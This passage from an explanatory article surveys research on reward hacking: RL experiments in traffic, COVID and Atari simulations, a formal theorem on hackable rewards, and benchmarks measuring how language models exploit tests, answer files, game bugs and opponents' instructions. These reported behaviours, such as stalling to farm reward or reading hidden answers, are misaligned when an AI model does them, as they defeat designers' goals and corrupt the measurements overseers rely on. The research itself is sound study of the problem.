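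They measured skill mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the training reward | True reward falls | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
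| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | too little weight on health | no | no |
| COVID | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| River Raid | too little weight on smooth flight | no | no |
| River Raid | survival without shooting, in place of the score | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

Larger networks scored worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, but in neither of the River Raid cases. In one of the River Raid cases, the agent earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived much longer and scored points for passing checkpoints. They presumably also learned to refuel, helped by a reward that penalized shooting the fuel containers.

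Some River Raid agents instead exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. A stationary plane does not crash or need to shoot, so the agent earns a high reward for survival.

The other River Raid reward put too little weight on smooth flight. This did no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the flawed reward kept rising. Whether greater skill lowers the true reward can therefore depend on whether one measures skill by network size or training time, even with the same game and reward.

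They also tried two changes outside River Raid. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control acceleration more finely left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one. Testing more of the population, which gave the COVID agent more accurate information, had a similar but smaller effect.

### Sudden shifts in behaviour

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size. The clearest example is a road that cars join from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

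Suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges at 20 km/h and slows the others from 30 to 28, the average speed is 27.6. If the ramp car never moves, the average is 28.5, so the flawed reward is higher even though one commuter never arrives.

In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but strict rules began before people could see signs of an outbreak. The reward didn't account for the political backlash this could cause.

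A designer who watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning, and checking the correlation between the flawed and true rewards would not have helped much. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 episodes per agent and found it negative only for the reward based on average speed. The correlation describes how the two rewards vary under one policy, so it can miss what happens when a stronger agent adopts a different one.

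They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each agent's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted agent. A detector guessing at random would rate a bad policy as more unusual than an acceptable one 50% of the time. Their detectors did so 45% to 89% of the time, and each fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

The researchers built the flaws into these rewards, so five cases out of nine can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. The count also depends on what they chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. That counts as a failure only if the designer cared more about cost than about risk.

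Evidence on the DQN family itself is thinner. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compared five algorithms, including DQN and Rainbow. They report that exploits usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, once agents were capable enough to find them. That timing is hard to reconcile with the amount of data they analysed. Their 15 environments, five algorithms and ten repeats make 750 training runs, so the 15,247 episodes they analysed average about 20 per run. They have since renamed the paper *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* and changed its subject to a detection method for both reinforcement learning and language models. The earlier figures are weak evidence about how skill affects a DQN.

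### When two rewards can disagree

Pan and colleagues treat an agent's power as the range of policies it can effectively search. Whether a reward is unhackable, in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define, also depends on a range of policies. Two rewards are *hackable* on a set if it contains two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

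Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement.

Suppose a designer of a River Raid agent wants a high score but rewards flight time. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Flight time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuel and shoot enemies | 10 minutes | 10,000 |
| B: shoot enemies but never refuel | 2 minutes | 6,000 |
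| C: neither shoot nor refuel | 2 minutes | 0 |
| Toss a coin before the game, then play A or C | 6 minutes on average | 5,000 on average |

With only A, B and C available, the two rewards are unhackable. Flight time ranks B and C equally, but it never reverses the order of a pair. Adding the coin toss makes the rewards hackable, because it gives a longer flight than B but a lower score. An agent that switched from B to the coin toss would do better by the designed reward but worse by the intended goal.

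Once a set contains every small variation on some policy, such pairs are almost unavoidable. The reason is that a return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. If one treats these counts as coordinates, each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. When the directions for two rewards differ, some small step goes up by one and down by the other. That is why Skalse and colleagues' theorem exempts only constant rewards and rewards with identical rankings.

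Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds when we consider only good policies, meaning all those within a fixed margin of the best return, however small the margin. It also holds for all policies that are nearly deterministic. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but it assumes nothing about how the environment works.

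This theorem does not cover a DQN that has stopped learning. Such a DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a fixed share of random actions, so it cannot adjust its action probabilities by small amounts. It could follow an enormous but finite number of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has a safe substitute that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

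They illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three rooms. If the true reward is 1 per room, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding only the attic is unsafe because the robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2).

Even when a safe substitute for the real score exists, the designer may not have chosen one. In Bowling, an agent can earn more clipped reward from 20 single pins than from twelve strikes, even though the strikes give a higher real score.

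### What this means for a limited learner

If two rewards rank some pair of policies in a set in opposite orders, adding more policies to the set does not remove that pair. More skill, by adding to the policies a learner can reach, can therefore make a safe reward hackable, but not the other way round. This fits the cases in which Pan and colleagues' larger networks did worse.

Still, a learner may never move from the better policy of such a pair to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that score low on the designed reward and high on the true one, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning. They suggest that future work weight disagreements by how likely a learner is to encounter them.

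*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition strict. It proves that a repaired reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the best one for that reward and a reference policy. This guarantee does not cover the policies that an agent passes through during training.

More skill can also lower the score before raising it. In the River Raid example, if an agent improved its flight time by moving from B to the coin toss and then to A, its score would fall from 6,000 to 5,000 and then rise to 10,000. A designer who stopped after the first step would conclude that skill widens the gap, although the best policy for flight time is also the best for the score.

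The agents that would not serve in Tennis also hadn't found a policy that was better by both the designed reward and the intended goal. More experience can help agents find such policies. Toromanoff and colleagues trained their Rainbow-IQN agent in three games with ten copies playing at once instead of one, but with the same number of network updates. The score rose from 28,015 to 274,491 in Asterix, from 6,091 to 9,901 in Ms. Pac-Man, and from 7,385 to 24,183 in Space Invaders. They suggest that the extra experience may have kept the agent from getting stuck. The experiment measured only scores, so it shows that more experience improved the designed reward, but it shows progress toward the intended goal only as far as the score reflects that goal.

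### Larger models and more reward training

Language models show both effects too. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents some tests and hid others. Almost all models did well on the visible tests. Scores fell less on the hidden tests for stronger models, but even the strongest did worse on them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, likewise found that larger models exploited faulty rewards less. Its largest model, with 32 billion weights, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with an improved reward.

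More reinforcement learning tends to have the opposite effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that training them to reason raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training, on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. The model trained mainly on human-style examples took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The models also differ in other parts of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

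General competence does not explain Thaman's results well. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed similar shares of the tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, while o3 took them in 11.8% of cases.

This may also explain why size helped some language models but hurt the agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations. *SpecBench* suggests that a larger language model may be better at inferring from the instructions what the designer wants. Pan and colleagues' agents, like a DQN, had only the flawed reward to learn from, so a larger network could only make them better at pursuing it.

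### Planted exploits in text games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games and had a program record every use, so they could measure exploits without watching every game. They gave each language model access to simulated files alongside the game. In some games, one file held the answer. In others, the files exposed a bug in the game's code. The Wordle bug, for instance, fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word, so guessing a single letter reveals the other four. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

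In each environment, each model played five sequences of three games, keeping its memory between games within a sequence. The exploit rate is the share of sequences with at least one exploit.

| Model | Answer file | Bug | Average over all four exploits | Games won without an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
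| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 40% | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 28.5% | 50.7% |

The last column counts wins only in games without an exploit, so it is a rough measure of skill. Its correlation with the average exploit rate is about 0.33, and only 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player. Among these models, skill barely predicts how often a model takes an exploit.

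A model may open a file without trying to cheat. The prompts told the models about the files and, in the single-player games, did not forbid reading them. Explicitly telling the models to avoid hacks and play fairly lowered the rates, but not to zero. Models that had used an exploit once nearly always used it again in later games, which is hard to explain as curiosity.

Game difficulty had a clearer effect. Roth and colleagues reduced the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and increased the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. Most models used exploits more often as the games got harder. Thaman found the same with harder versions of the tool-use tasks, in which a successful honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to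 19.6% for o3.

Models used the exploit less often when it was harder to find. When Roth and colleagues told the models where the Wordle answer was, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read it, but neither did when they had to search for the file. Three other models still found it, but less often as the researchers hid the file deeper and finally encrypted it.

Greater skill therefore makes exploits easier to find, but it also makes the honest solution easier, which reduces the use of exploits. On a fixed task with an obvious exploit, a stronger model may cheat less. That advantage can disappear if people then give it harder tasks.

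How often models exploit a shortcut also depends heavily on the kind of shortcut. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked models to build statistical predictors from data in which a shortcut raised the visible score but failed on new data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a shortcut in 69.4% of runs, compared with an exploit rate of 9.5% in the text games. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 50.0% and 8.5%.

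Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in that test, at 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%. A model that hardly attempts the task, like the Tennis agents that never served, has few chances to exploit it.
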